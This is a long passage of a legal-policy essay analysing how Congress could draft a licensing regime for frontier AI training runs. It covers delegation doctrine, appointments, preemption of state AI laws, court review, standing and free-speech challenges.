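Legislators should still draft precisely. Six justices, some relying on the doctrine and some not, refused to read a large power into the general verb "regulate". The case concerned taxation, over which Congress is especially protective, so it does not decide what "regulate" would mean in an AI law. But if an AI law used only that verb, a firm's lawyers would point out that Congress has expressly required licenses for reactors and approval for new drugs, and ask why it had not done so for AI. The statute should state that nobody may start a covered run without approval.

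*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also ended a forty-year practice in which judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to define a term. Judges then check that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and gave sound reasons.

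If a law requires fresh approval after a "substantial modification" without defining the term, judges will decide whether another month of reinforcement learning counts. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by requiring the Under Secretary to write criteria for the term within 180 days. But in the July text that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published, the rulemaking section mistakenly cites definitions by letter, although they are numbered. The citations make sense if each letter stands for its place in the alphabet, so that (l) means paragraph 12. A judge would probably read them that way, but a firm could still dispute which definition applies.

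Congress can also delegate too much. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, though the Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking one since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), challengers argued that Congress should have capped the amount the telephone-subsidy program could raise. The Court disagreed, six to three, because the law specified whom the program should help and with what services, and let the agency raise only enough to provide them.

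An AI license could easily meet this standard. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk partly by numbers: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A law that required only that training be "safe" might also survive, but three justices have already dissented, so such vague wording would add unnecessary legal risk.

### What to write into the statute

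| Decision | What the statute should fix | What rules can add |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The acts that need approval, a starting threshold, and how far it may move | Updated numbers and methods of counting |
| Test for approval | The harms that matter and how much risk is too much | Technical tests, security levels, the form of a safety case |
| Burden of proof | Who must convince whom at each stage | The kinds of evidence to submit |
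| Deadlines | The time limit, the outcome if it passes, and when the clock stops | What makes an application complete |
| Remedies | Powers to refuse, suspend, impose conditions and penalize | Timetables for fixing minor breaches |

The burden of proof and what happens after a missed deadline belong in the statute because they depend on how bad legislators think it is to stop a safe run or let a dangerous one proceed. Engineers have no special authority on that question. Remedies belong in the statute too, because courts might not let an agency create its own. Bullock warns that courts have grown skeptical of agencies that read a general rulemaking power broadly, and would prefer that the statute grant the enforcement power.

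The trigger is harder to write, because the wording most likely to survive a court challenge is a number, and numbers go out of date. A broad phrase such as "models capable of catastrophic harm" lasts longer but leaves firms and judges unsure what it covers. Agency rules are meant to solve this, but the agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and answer them, which often takes a year or more. Mark and Scher warn that this may be too slow for AI.

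The FRONTIER Act adds at least 180 days before a change to its thresholds takes effect. Suppose a licensing law copied that delay but, unlike the FRONTIER Act, allowed the threshold to be lowered. If a rule took a year to write and six months to take effect, and algorithmic efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the computation needed to train a given model would fall about fifteenfold in those 18 months. A 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress would have been slower still, because the commerce secretary would have recommended changes to the definition of a frontier model every two years, and Congress would then have had to enact them.

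Drug law offers a better model. Chemists used to evade bans by slightly altering a banned drug, so in 1984 Congress let the attorney general temporarily ban a new substance to avoid an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The government must give 30 days' notice, and the ban now lasts two years, with a possible one-year extension, while officials go through the ordinary procedure. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld this power, even though people could go to prison for breaking a temporary ban. An AI statute could similarly let the agency lower its threshold for two years, after a written finding and 30 days' notice, but never below a minimum set by Congress.

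### Confirmation, money and reports

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Senate confirms every other under secretary of commerce. The post suggests that the exception is an accident of naming, because the earlier draft gave most of the Under Secretary's duties to a director of CAISI.

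This creates a legal risk, whether or not it was an accident. The Constitution requires Senate confirmation for principal officers but lets Congress allow department heads to appoint "inferior" ones. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court found that patent judges appointed by a department head had too much power for inferior officers, because no Senate-confirmed official could review their decisions. The FRONTIER Act reserves emergency orders for the Senate-confirmed secretary, so the risk for those orders is small. Giving an Under Secretary the final decision on training licenses would be much harder to defend, and the first firm denied a license would probably challenge that authority in court.

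Confirmation would remove that argument and let senators ask a nominee how much uncertainty about a model is too much. Senators could also leave the post empty, so a deputy needs the power to decide applications. Confirmation happens only once, and senators learn little from it about the decisions the official will make two years later.

Budgets come up every year, but they are a blunt way to control an agency. Federal law lets people barred from owning guns apply to have the right restored. In 1992 Congress began prohibiting the bureau that handled these applications from spending money on them. In *United States v. Bean* (2002), the Supreme Court held that judges could not decide an application instead, because the bureau had not actually refused it. A similar budget clause would stop every covered training run under a system of prior approval and let every run through under notice and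 wait, without Congress voting on whether training was dangerous.

A government shutdown could have the same effect by accident. The one that began in October 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the 30-day waiting period for mergers. The statute should pause the agency's deadline when its funding lapses or, better, let the agency keep paying reviewers from fees.

Reports take less effort and are more precise, provided they cover the right decisions. The FRONTIER Act gives the commerce secretary three days to send four congressional committees a copy of any emergency order and the reasons for it. The secretary must also report every six months on how the power has been used. But the secretary need not tell the committees when a verifier's warning led to no order, and a dangerous mistake would be hardest to see in those cases. A licensing law should make the agency report every approval that its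 technical staff opposed, in a classified annex if necessary.

### Expiry dates and the Congressional Review Act

An expiry date forces Congress to reconsider a law, but the law may lapse even if most members support it. The federal program for protecting high-risk chemical plants from terrorists lapsed in July 2023, and the government lost its authority over roughly 3,200 sites. A long-term renewal of the 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats has also stalled, partly because of objections to the agency involved, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

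If the licensing requirement for training runs expired, firms could suddenly train anything they liked. It would be safer to put expiry dates on particular rules, with the previous version returning if nobody renews them, and to require Congress's auditors to review the whole system every few years.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel agency rules. Agencies must send Congress their new rules, and for a limited time the Senate can vote on a resolution of disapproval without a filibuster. Both chambers must pass the resolution, and the President must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Presidents rarely want to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the act matters mostly after a new President takes office. Congress used it successfully once before 2017, then 16 times in 2017 and 2018.

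Once Congress cancels a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form without a new law. This is a problem for a technical agency. If Congress canceled a rule on testing checkpoints over one bad provision, nobody could be sure how different the replacement had to be. Congress also cannot use the act to strengthen a weak rule.

The Congressional Review Act excludes rules that apply only to particular parties, so it should not cover the approval of a single training run. But in 2025 Congress used it to cancel federal waivers for California's vehicle-emission standards, although the Government Accountability Office had concluded that the waivers were not rules. A licensing statute should specify whether the act covers individual approvals.

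### Why one chamber cannot veto a license

Some legislators will want a quicker way to overrule the agency, and Congress used to have one. An immigration law let the attorney general suspend a person's deportation but allowed either chamber of Congress to reverse the decision on its own. Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, won a suspension in 1974. The House canceled it the next year.

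In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the House could not overturn an executive branch decision by its own vote. The vote was legislation because it changed the legal rights of someone outside Congress. Under the Constitution, legislation must pass both chambers and then go to the President to sign or veto. The House had acted without the Senate or the President.

By the same reasoning, Congress could not let the Senate alone revoke a training license, or let the House alone block an agency's approval before it took effect. Even a vote by both chambers would be invalid if it never went to the President. Justice White, dissenting, thought the ruling would leave Congress to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving away power it could not supervise.

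Congress can still reserve the right to block an approval by joint resolution, which the President can veto. Experience with arms sales suggests this is a weak check, since Congress has never stopped a sale this way. In 2019 both chambers voted against sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but President Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

If the statute instead forbids a run until Congress passes a joint resolution *approving* it, either chamber can stop the run by doing nothing. *Chadha* does not prevent this, because the firm has no right to train until both chambers and the President have acted.

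### Should Congress approve individual runs?

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), published by the Institute for Law & AI in May, proposes a similar arrangement for the government's own AI. Congress would ban AI from certain sensitive government work by default, which could include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To use a system for such work, the President would send Congress a description of it, with test results, safeguards and a list of permitted users. Congress could negotiate changes and then pass an ordinary law approving that deployment.

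The soldiers and civil servants whom AI would replace can refuse an illegal order, and fear of prosecution gives them a reason to. An obedient AI system might do the work of a whole department without refusing illegal orders. O'Keefe reasons that since the Senate examines the person who runs a department, Congress should examine an AI system that does most of the department's work. Reviewing particular proposals also means legislators don't have to foresee every design choice.

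O'Keefe accepts that gridlock is a reasonable objection and thinks Congress would need its own experts. The proposed Congressional AI Research Office would have separate majority and minority staffs and some nonpartisan specialists, so that members of each party would have advisers they trust.

Most of this does not transfer to private training runs. Congress has a special reason to check the President's use of AI, since an agency that answers to the President may not do so. An agency can regulate a private firm in the ordinary way. Under O'Keefe's proposal, testing and development would also be approved in advance, because otherwise the executive could not build a system to show to Congress. Congress would therefore be judging government systems that already worked, but before a private training run it would have only the forecasts that the agency already finds hard to judge.

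Legislative approval can also take longer than a training run. In 2002 Congress approved a nuclear-waste repository at Yucca Mountain over Nevada's objection, under special rules that limited delay. The process still took 106 days from the state's objection to the President's signature, nearly twice as long as the 60-day training run in the earlier example. Congress later cut off the project's funding, and the repository never opened.

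Individual votes would also be unfair to applicants. A firm whose resolution never reaches the floor can't ask for reasons or appeal, as it could if an agency had turned it down. It may also suspect that a rival with a data center in an influential member's district would have done better. If Congress passed a law forbidding one named firm's run, the firm could challenge it as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes without a trial.

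A better use of the idea would be for Congress to forbid a whole category of training, such as runs in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement, until it passed a law opening that category. The agency would then decide individual applications within it. This would put elected members on record about the largest question without requiring them to read test results for ten runs a year. O'Keefe's research office would be worth having in any case, because Congress needs people who can understand the agency's reports.

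### State laws

Three state legislatures have acted while Congress negotiates. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California generally allows 15 days for a report and New York 72 hours. Illinois also requires an outside audit.

These laws delegate very little, which limits what officials can require. Bullock points out that xAI can comply with California's law by publishing a short framework in general terms, and that officials have no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards, but the field has few, and the law doesn't expressly give any agency power to write them. New York's financial regulator can make some rules, but Bullock doubts it could regulate California software companies as thoroughly as the Commerce Department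 could.

A state could go further and license training within its borders, but a firm could avoid the license by using a data center in another state. The state has more leverage over models sold to its residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. But if ten states each required a separate license and each wrongly refused 10% of safe models, independently of the others, all ten would approve only 35% of safe models. In practice the errors would overlap, so the share would be higher, but this is still the best argument for one federal license that overrides state ones.

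### Preemption

The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's could be invalid where it conflicted with federal rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. The group is right that a President cannot repeal a state law by order, but pressure can lead a state to weaken its own law. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had decided the suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department.

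The first congressional attempt, the Great American AI Act draft, went too far. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. Roll Call reported that even its sponsors expected it to override a California law on disclosing training data, as well as the frontier laws. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Bullock thinks courts would apply the clause to any law that firms could realistically obey only by changing how they train, perhaps including some child-safety laws. Bullock would find a narrower trade very reasonable, with federal duties replacing only state duties of the same kind.

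The FRONTIER Act comes closer to that trade. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. But "new" could also mean adopted after the bill passes, in which case all three laws would survive. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide which meaning is better, and might not choose the sponsors'.

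The bill also protects "generally applicable" state laws, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* finds very little agreement among experts about what the phrase means.

Two other consequences have received too little attention. The auditing clause covers any state requirement concerning catastrophic risk that a developer obtain "approval" for training or release, so the bill would probably forbid a state training license without creating a federal one. The incident-reporting clause covers any "AI model", but the federal reporting duty covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, the clause would stop a state from requiring a report when thieves stole a dangerous model trained with fewer operations, even though no federal duty would apply.

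The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no expiry date, unlike the earlier draft's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, calls it "a bold bet" to replace named state laws with a federal version that might not survive in court. If judges struck down the federal duties but left the preemption in force, developers would not have to follow either those duties or the displaced state laws.

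In November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws would stand if they were more protective than the federal one. This would close some of the gaps, but someone would have to decide what counts as more protective. That is easy when comparing a 72-hour reporting deadline with a 15-day one, but much harder when comparing a state's audit with a federal license, or a strict test for a few models with a mild one for many.

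A licensing law could avoid much of that argument by listing the state duties it replaces. States would lose the power to license a training run that the federal agency also licenses, but keep their powers over every model below the federal threshold. They could also keep their reporting requirements, since a second report costs a firm little and cannot delay a run. The statute should postpone any preemption until the federal agency is deciding applications, and restore the states' powers if a court suspends the federal system or Congress stops funding it.

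## Designing court review of approvals and refusals

Suppose the agency refuses to let a firm start the 60-day run in the earlier example, and the firm wants a judge to overturn the refusal. Reactor law provides one route. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court described how an application for a construction permit went from the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to a public hearing before a three-member licensing board, then through appeals within the Commission, and only then to a federal court of appeals.

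A drafter could also adapt the FRONTIER Act's rules for lawsuits over emergency orders. The July text, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), lets a developer ask for a hearing inside the Commerce Department. The developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The developer then has 30 days to appeal the court's decision to the D.C. Circuit.

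Sending every case to one city stops firms from shopping for a sympathetic judge and lets a few judges learn the subject. A trial court makes sense for an emergency order because the agency may have gathered little written evidence, and a trial judge can hear witnesses. A trial court mostly adds a stage to the review of a refused license, since an appeals court can read the agency's file just as well, so a licensing law should send refusals straight to an appeals court.

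A firm challenging a refusal usually can't present new experiments in court. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), the founders of a proposed bank in South Carolina sued after a federal official refused them a charter, and an appeals court ordered a trial to decide the facts afresh. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that judges had to rely on the file the official had used and send the case back to the official if the file didn't explain the refusal. A firm therefore has to make its case before the agency closes the file, and the statute should let it respond to the staff's assessment before then.

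The standard of review is how closely the court examines the agency's decision. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on federal agencies, requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), officials had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts without seriously considering an airbags-only rule. The Supreme Court held that an agency acts arbitrarily if it ignores an important part of the problem, relies on factors Congress didn't intend, or gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

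Congress could instead let judges decide each application afresh, but that would make the court the licensing body. The ordinary standard of review is strict enough to catch a careless refusal. If inspectors managed to break into the data center and the firm has no plan to fix the weakness, a court would almost certainly uphold a refusal on that ground. A refusal based on what the model might learn to do is more likely to be overturned, and the outcome depends on how far judges trust the agency's forecast.

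### How far judges trust a forecast

In *Baltimore Gas*, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment, although no permanent store existed. The D.C. Circuit struck this down because it kept doubts about storage from affecting any licensing decision. The Supreme Court reversed without dissent. It reasoned that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", and that a court reviewing such predictions must generally be "at its most deferential".

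The rest of the reasoning was narrower. The assumption was one figure in a table that overstated other releases, and the Commission used it for a limited purpose. The Commission had also openly discussed what could go wrong. For instance, its staff had estimated that a meteor big enough to damage the store would hit a given square kilometer once in 50 trillion years.

An AI agency has no comparable figure for the chance that a model learns to build a weapon. It could probably still satisfy a court, whether or not its forecast was right, by publishing its range of forecasts, explaining how well smaller models had predicted larger ones in the past, and saying what evidence would lead it to revise them. In *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court accepted regulators' assumption that permanent storage of nuclear waste would have no significant environmental impact, yet more than forty years later the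 United States still has no permanent storage site for spent reactor fuel.

The Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, and the D.C. Circuit faulted the board's environmental review for neglecting the extra drilling and refining. The justices reversed 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) finds that the opinion goes beyond precedent by requiring deference on nearly every choice an agency makes in an environmental review.

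*Seven County* would help an AI agency less than it seems to, because the environmental law in that case only requires agencies to study and disclose effects. ACOEL, a college of environmental lawyers, points out that the ruling doesn't change how courts review an agency's decision under its own governing statute. Refusing a training license would be that kind of decision, so *Baltimore Gas* is the better precedent.

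Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, notes that this deference is odd given the same Court's distrust of agencies in *Loper Bright*. The two decisions are consistent in one respect, since judges now defer to agencies on predictions but not on what a statute means. A firm's lawyers will therefore try to turn technical disputes into legal ones. They would lose an argument about whether the model will probably find new security flaws, but they might win one about whether finding them counts as a "catastrophic risk".

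How cautious the agency may be also depends on the statute. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit let officials restrict lead in gasoline before anyone had proved harm, because the law covered emissions that "will endanger" health. Four years later, the Supreme Court threw out a tighter limit on benzene in workplaces because officials hadn't first found a significant risk. In the lead opinion's examples, a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly not significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing gasoline vapor might well be.

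If a law let the agency refuse runs posing "a risk of catastrophe," courts could read it as precautionary or not. If Congress wants the precautionary reading, it should say that the agency may refuse a run before anyone has shown harm, and that doubt about the forecast counts against the firm.

This deference assumes that experts made the decision. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When is Expertise Based Deference Warranted* (2025) suggests that courts check whether the agency had relevant experts, consulted them, and gave scientific reasons for departing from their advice. It applies these questions to a proposal to withdraw the federal finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which relied partly on a handful of scientists picked by the energy secretary. An AI statute could require the same check. If the agency's head overrode the staff's written assessment without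 a technical reason, the court would not have to defer to the agency's forecast. The rule should cover approvals as well as refusals, since an approval can be just as political.

### While the case is pending

A federal appeal often takes most of a year. Even if the firm wins, several competitors may have caught up by then, so it will ask for interim relief, a temporary order that applies until the court decides.

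Under *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), judges deciding whether to grant preliminary relief consider whether the party seeking it is likely to win, whether that party would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how the hardships compare and what the public interest requires. A firm that has been refused approval has a decent argument on irreparable harm, because it usually can't recover lost profits from the government. But under prior approval, suspending the refusal doesn't help the firm, because it becomes an applicant again and still can't train. To help it, the judge would have to order the agency to permit the run, and few judges would do that on a first reading of the file.

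Where firms may train unless the government stops them, a judge can let a run go ahead by suspending the government's order. The default therefore largely determines what a judge can do in the first weeks. The FRONTIER Act lets firms train by default but leans toward caution, since an emergency order stays in force during a lawsuit unless the judge suspends it.

A licensing law could let the court allow part of a training run if the dispute was only about the forecast, and the data center and containment had passed inspection. The firm would train to the first checkpoint and keep the weights sealed, and both sides could then argue from a measurement. This option wouldn't be suitable if the agency feared that the model would escape during training.

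A firm that successfully challenges a refusal in court normally gets a new decision from the agency rather than a license. In 1943 the Supreme Court threw out an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission because the commission's reasons were wrong. The commission reached the same result with better reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947. That outcome is fair enough if it comes quickly. The statute should give the agency perhaps 30 days to decide again, and should let the court order approval if the only ground for refusal proves invalid.

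### When nobody can challenge an approval

If the agency approves the run, people outside the firm who object can challenge the decision in federal court only if they have standing. They must show a concrete injury, already suffered or imminent, that the approval causes and a court can remedy. A firm that is refused approval has standing automatically.

In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to make an abortion drug easier to get. They didn't prescribe the drug, and the Supreme Court unanimously found their predicted injuries too remote to give them standing. The doctors argued that if they couldn't sue, perhaps nobody could. The Court answered that even if that were true, it wouldn't entitle them to sue, and that some disputes belong in the political process.

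A small risk spread over many people can sometimes be enough for a group to sue. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenge a rule on a chemical that damages the ozone layer. The added lifetime risk of skin cancer was only about 1 in 200,000 per person, but the group had nearly half a million members, so the court inferred that two to four of them would develop the disease.

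This reasoning fails for catastrophes. Suppose a training run has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a disaster that would injure 1% of Americans. Each person again faces a risk of 1 in 200,000, and a group of 500,000 can again expect 2.5 injured members on average. With unrelated cancers, the chance that at least one member suffers is about 92%. With the disaster, it is about 0.05%, because either thousands of members would be injured or none would. A judge who asks whether any member is likely to be hurt would therefore answer yes for the cancers and no for the disaster, even though the expected harm is the same. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit said it wanted a "substantial probability" of harm, which makes a suit over the disaster risk close to hopeless.

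The people most likely to have standing are poorly suited to challenge an approval because their interests differ from the public's. A neighbor of the data center could sue over noise or exhaust from its generators, and a rival could sue over lost business. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court let a radio station appeal a competitor's license even though the law didn't protect stations from competition. Rival AI developers would be expert and well-funded challengers, but they would choose cases for commercial advantage and might not sue if doing so could invite the same scrutiny of their own runs.

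Procedural rules can also keep people out of court. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the state and a local landowner asked a court to cancel a license to store nuclear waste in west Texas. The Supreme Court held that neither could sue because neither was a party to the licensing proceeding, although the landowner had asked to join and the commission had refused. A statute with the same wording would let an AI agency decide who could later sue it.

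Inaction is even harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the FDA to act against the unapproved use of drugs for lethal injection. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts presumptively can't review an agency's choice not to enforce the law. Courts may review that choice if the statute tells the agency when it must act.

The FRONTIER Act builds in this imbalance. The commerce secretary "may" issue an emergency order, so a decision not to issue one would probably be unreviewable. The secretary must respond within 14 days when a developer asks to have an order lifted, but doesn't have to respond to a verifier that warns of imminent catastrophe.

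Even a challenger who gets into court and wins may not stop the run. According to Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, the Supreme Court recognized in *Seven County* that a court sending a flawed environmental review back to an agency need not always cancel the approval in the meantime. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead as a result. A judge can still halt a half-built railway later, but a 60-day training run would produce a finished model before the agency had rewritten its reasons.

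### Giving the public a way in

Many environmental laws contain a citizen suit provision, which lets private people sue polluters or the agency that enforces the law. Congress can create this right to sue, but the Constitution still requires plaintiffs to show an injury. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the plaintiffs sued under the Endangered Species Act, which let "any person" sue, and said they meant to return abroad some day to see threatened animals. The Supreme Court dismissed the case for lack of standing.

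A citizen suit would still help the few people who have standing, provided the statute gives them a duty to enforce. The law could say that the agency *shall* refuse a run if the firm has not tested its containment, which is much easier to enforce than a power to refuse runs the agency considers unsafe. The law should also excuse public-interest plaintiffs from posting a large bond. Courts can require whoever wins a temporary order to post security against the other side's losses, and two weeks of idle chips in the example would cost $34 million to $50 million.

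A public advocate avoids part of the standing problem by taking part in the agency's own proceedings, before a case reaches court. The constitutional rule on standing doesn't apply there, so Congress can let anyone it chooses take part. Many states have a consumer advocate who opposes electricity companies when they ask regulators for higher prices. Without a similar advocate for AI, the agency would hear mainly from the firm. An advocate with a few engineers could read the firm's confidential application, propose tests and file objections that the agency had to answer in writing.

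Letting the advocate sue is more difficult. In 1995 the Supreme Court refused to let a Labor Department official appeal a workers' compensation ruling because the statute hadn't clearly allowed it, but said that Congress could grant such a right. The larger problem is that a President who can dismiss both the advocate and the agency's head can order the advocate to drop the case. State attorneys general are more independent, but they must also show an injury. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court held that two states lacked standing to sue to make the federal government arrest more immigrants, although they said that its policy cost them money.

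Deadlines are the easiest remedy for delay. Federal courts can compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but only if the law requires that specific act. Even then, a deadline alone may not be enough. In 1991 a generic drug maker showed the D.C. Circuit that the FDA was routinely missing its 180-day limit. The judges agreed that the agency was breaking the law but refused to order a decision, because that would only have moved one company ahead of others in the queue.

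An AI agency would have a shorter queue, with perhaps ten applications a year. The statute could require courts to order a decision within a week of a missed deadline, and require the agency to answer any verifier's warning with written reasons within, say, five days. A verifier or state official with a legal right to that answer would also have a stronger claim to standing than a worried citizen, though no court has tested that arrangement.

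### Whether a training license restrains speech

The firm also has constitutional arguments. Legislators can answer most of those about major questions and delegation by drafting the statute carefully, but the arguments about free speech and due process remain.

In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed an export license. Lawfare recounts that a district court held both the program's source code and his paper about it to be protected speech. A Ninth Circuit panel agreed about source code in 1999 but left open the status of object code, the version that only machines read. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before the court could decide, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding.

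Mark and Scher place model weights on the object-code side of that line because nobody writes the weights or exchanges ideas by reading them. Training algorithms are probably protected, since engineers write, read and discuss them. Mark and Scher conclude that a carefully drafted licensing law would probably be permissible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which lists a version of the paper as Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), cautions that the paper is outside the supervising team's expertise and is only a starting point.

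Paradis (2024) argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that laws aimed at the size or development of language models should face strict scrutiny. Under that standard, the government must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Paradis accepts that the government can regulate algorithms fairly freely, because they are mostly instructions, but argues that a model's weights encode a vast collection of human speech that people selected, and that *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) protects the curation of other people's speech. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis doesn't think it matters that humans can't read the weights, since they can't read the pits on a compact disc either.

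The compact-disc argument is weaker than it looks because a model, unlike a disc, which plays back speech that somebody put on it, produces answers that nobody chose. The argument about selection is stronger. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on ink and paper that singled out the press and, because of an exemption, fell almost entirely on a few large newspapers. A firm's lawyers would argue that a compute threshold singles out large language models in the same way.

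The best reply to a First Amendment objection is that the threshold applies equally to a model trained on poetry and one trained on protein structures, and that the government's reasons concern theft, escape and physical harm. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing the sale of TikTok's American business. It unanimously upheld the law under a less demanding test because the law's justification didn't depend on what anyone said. The decision relied on the fact that a foreign adversary had control, so it helps an AI agency but doesn't settle the question.

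Courts have barely begun to consider AI itself. According to Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, the first judge to face the issue was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, and the parties settled. Lyons thinks much of it is speech. Those who share that view disagree about whose speech it is. Salib (2024) argues that it is nobody's, and cites some scholars who attribute it to the programmers and others who leave room for the AI to hold rights. The Cato Institute says that "AI tools are speech" and objects that one official could suppress a whole model.

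If these arguments succeed, they could shift the burden of proof to the government. Maryland once required cinemas to get a censor's approval for every film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed such a system only if the censor bore the burden of proof, the censor had to approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and the court ruled promptly. Applied to training runs, those rules would replace prior approval with something close to merger review, where the government must sue to stop a deal.

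Later cases soften this. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that a permit system that applies regardless of what people say doesn't need *Freedman*'s safeguards, though it does need clear standards and access to a court. Mark and Scher advise legislators to assume strong protection anyway and put the burden on the government. That seems excessive at the training stage, where the speech claim is weakest and the firm holds the evidence. Fixed deadlines, written standards and fast review have few drawbacks and belong in the law whether or not *Freedman* applies. The law could also provide that if a court finds *Freedman* binding, the burden shifts to the government but the waiting period remains.

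The agency also needs to choose its grounds for refusal carefully. If it refuses a run because the model would explain how to make a pathogen, courts could apply strict scrutiny, because that reason concerns content in a way that a containment failure does not. *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (Adler 2021) argues against courts giving agencies their usual latitude on science when constitutional rights are at stake, so *Baltimore Gas* might be little help in the cases where the agency needed it most. Security and control are safer grounds at the training stage. Questions about what the model will tell people can mostly wait for release, when officials have test results.

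The application compels speech, since the firm must describe its data and tests. xAI has challenged California's law on disclosing training data as compelled speech. LawAI reports that a federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026 but thought xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing" as the case developed, and that the company appealed. California's law requires publication, so a confidential filing that an agency needs for its decision should be easier to defend.

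Free speech law also widens the imbalance over who can sue. After the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, the AI policy writer Dean Ball asked, in a post quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, who outside the laboratories had standing to bring First Amendment cases. Customers could plausibly contest an order withdrawing a model they use, because the Constitution protects listeners as well as speakers. A model that doesn't exist yet has no customers, so this argument is more useful against a ban on release than against a refusal to permit training.

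One provision of the FRONTIER Act would needlessly invite a constitutional challenge. It bars courts from reviewing a provisional emergency order until the secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the section itself, or the secretary's structure or authority, is unconstitutional. Suppose the secretary shut down a model to punish its developer for criticizing the President, similar to the retaliation Anthropic alleged in its lawsuit over its Pentagon designation. The developer's claim might not fit the exception, because it would challenge one order rather than the statute. Judges are reluctant to read a law as barring such claims, but a short amendment would remove the doubt.

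### When a firm has something to lose

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away a person's property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair hearing. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a benefit counts as property only if the person has a "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it, rather than just a hope of getting it. The teacher in that case had no such claim to the renewal of his one-year contract, so he had no right to a hearing on why the university didn't renew it.

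For a training run, that claim probably grows in stages:

| Stage | What the firm holds | Process it can probably demand |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chips, code and data, but no permission | None before a refusal, beyond what the statute gives |
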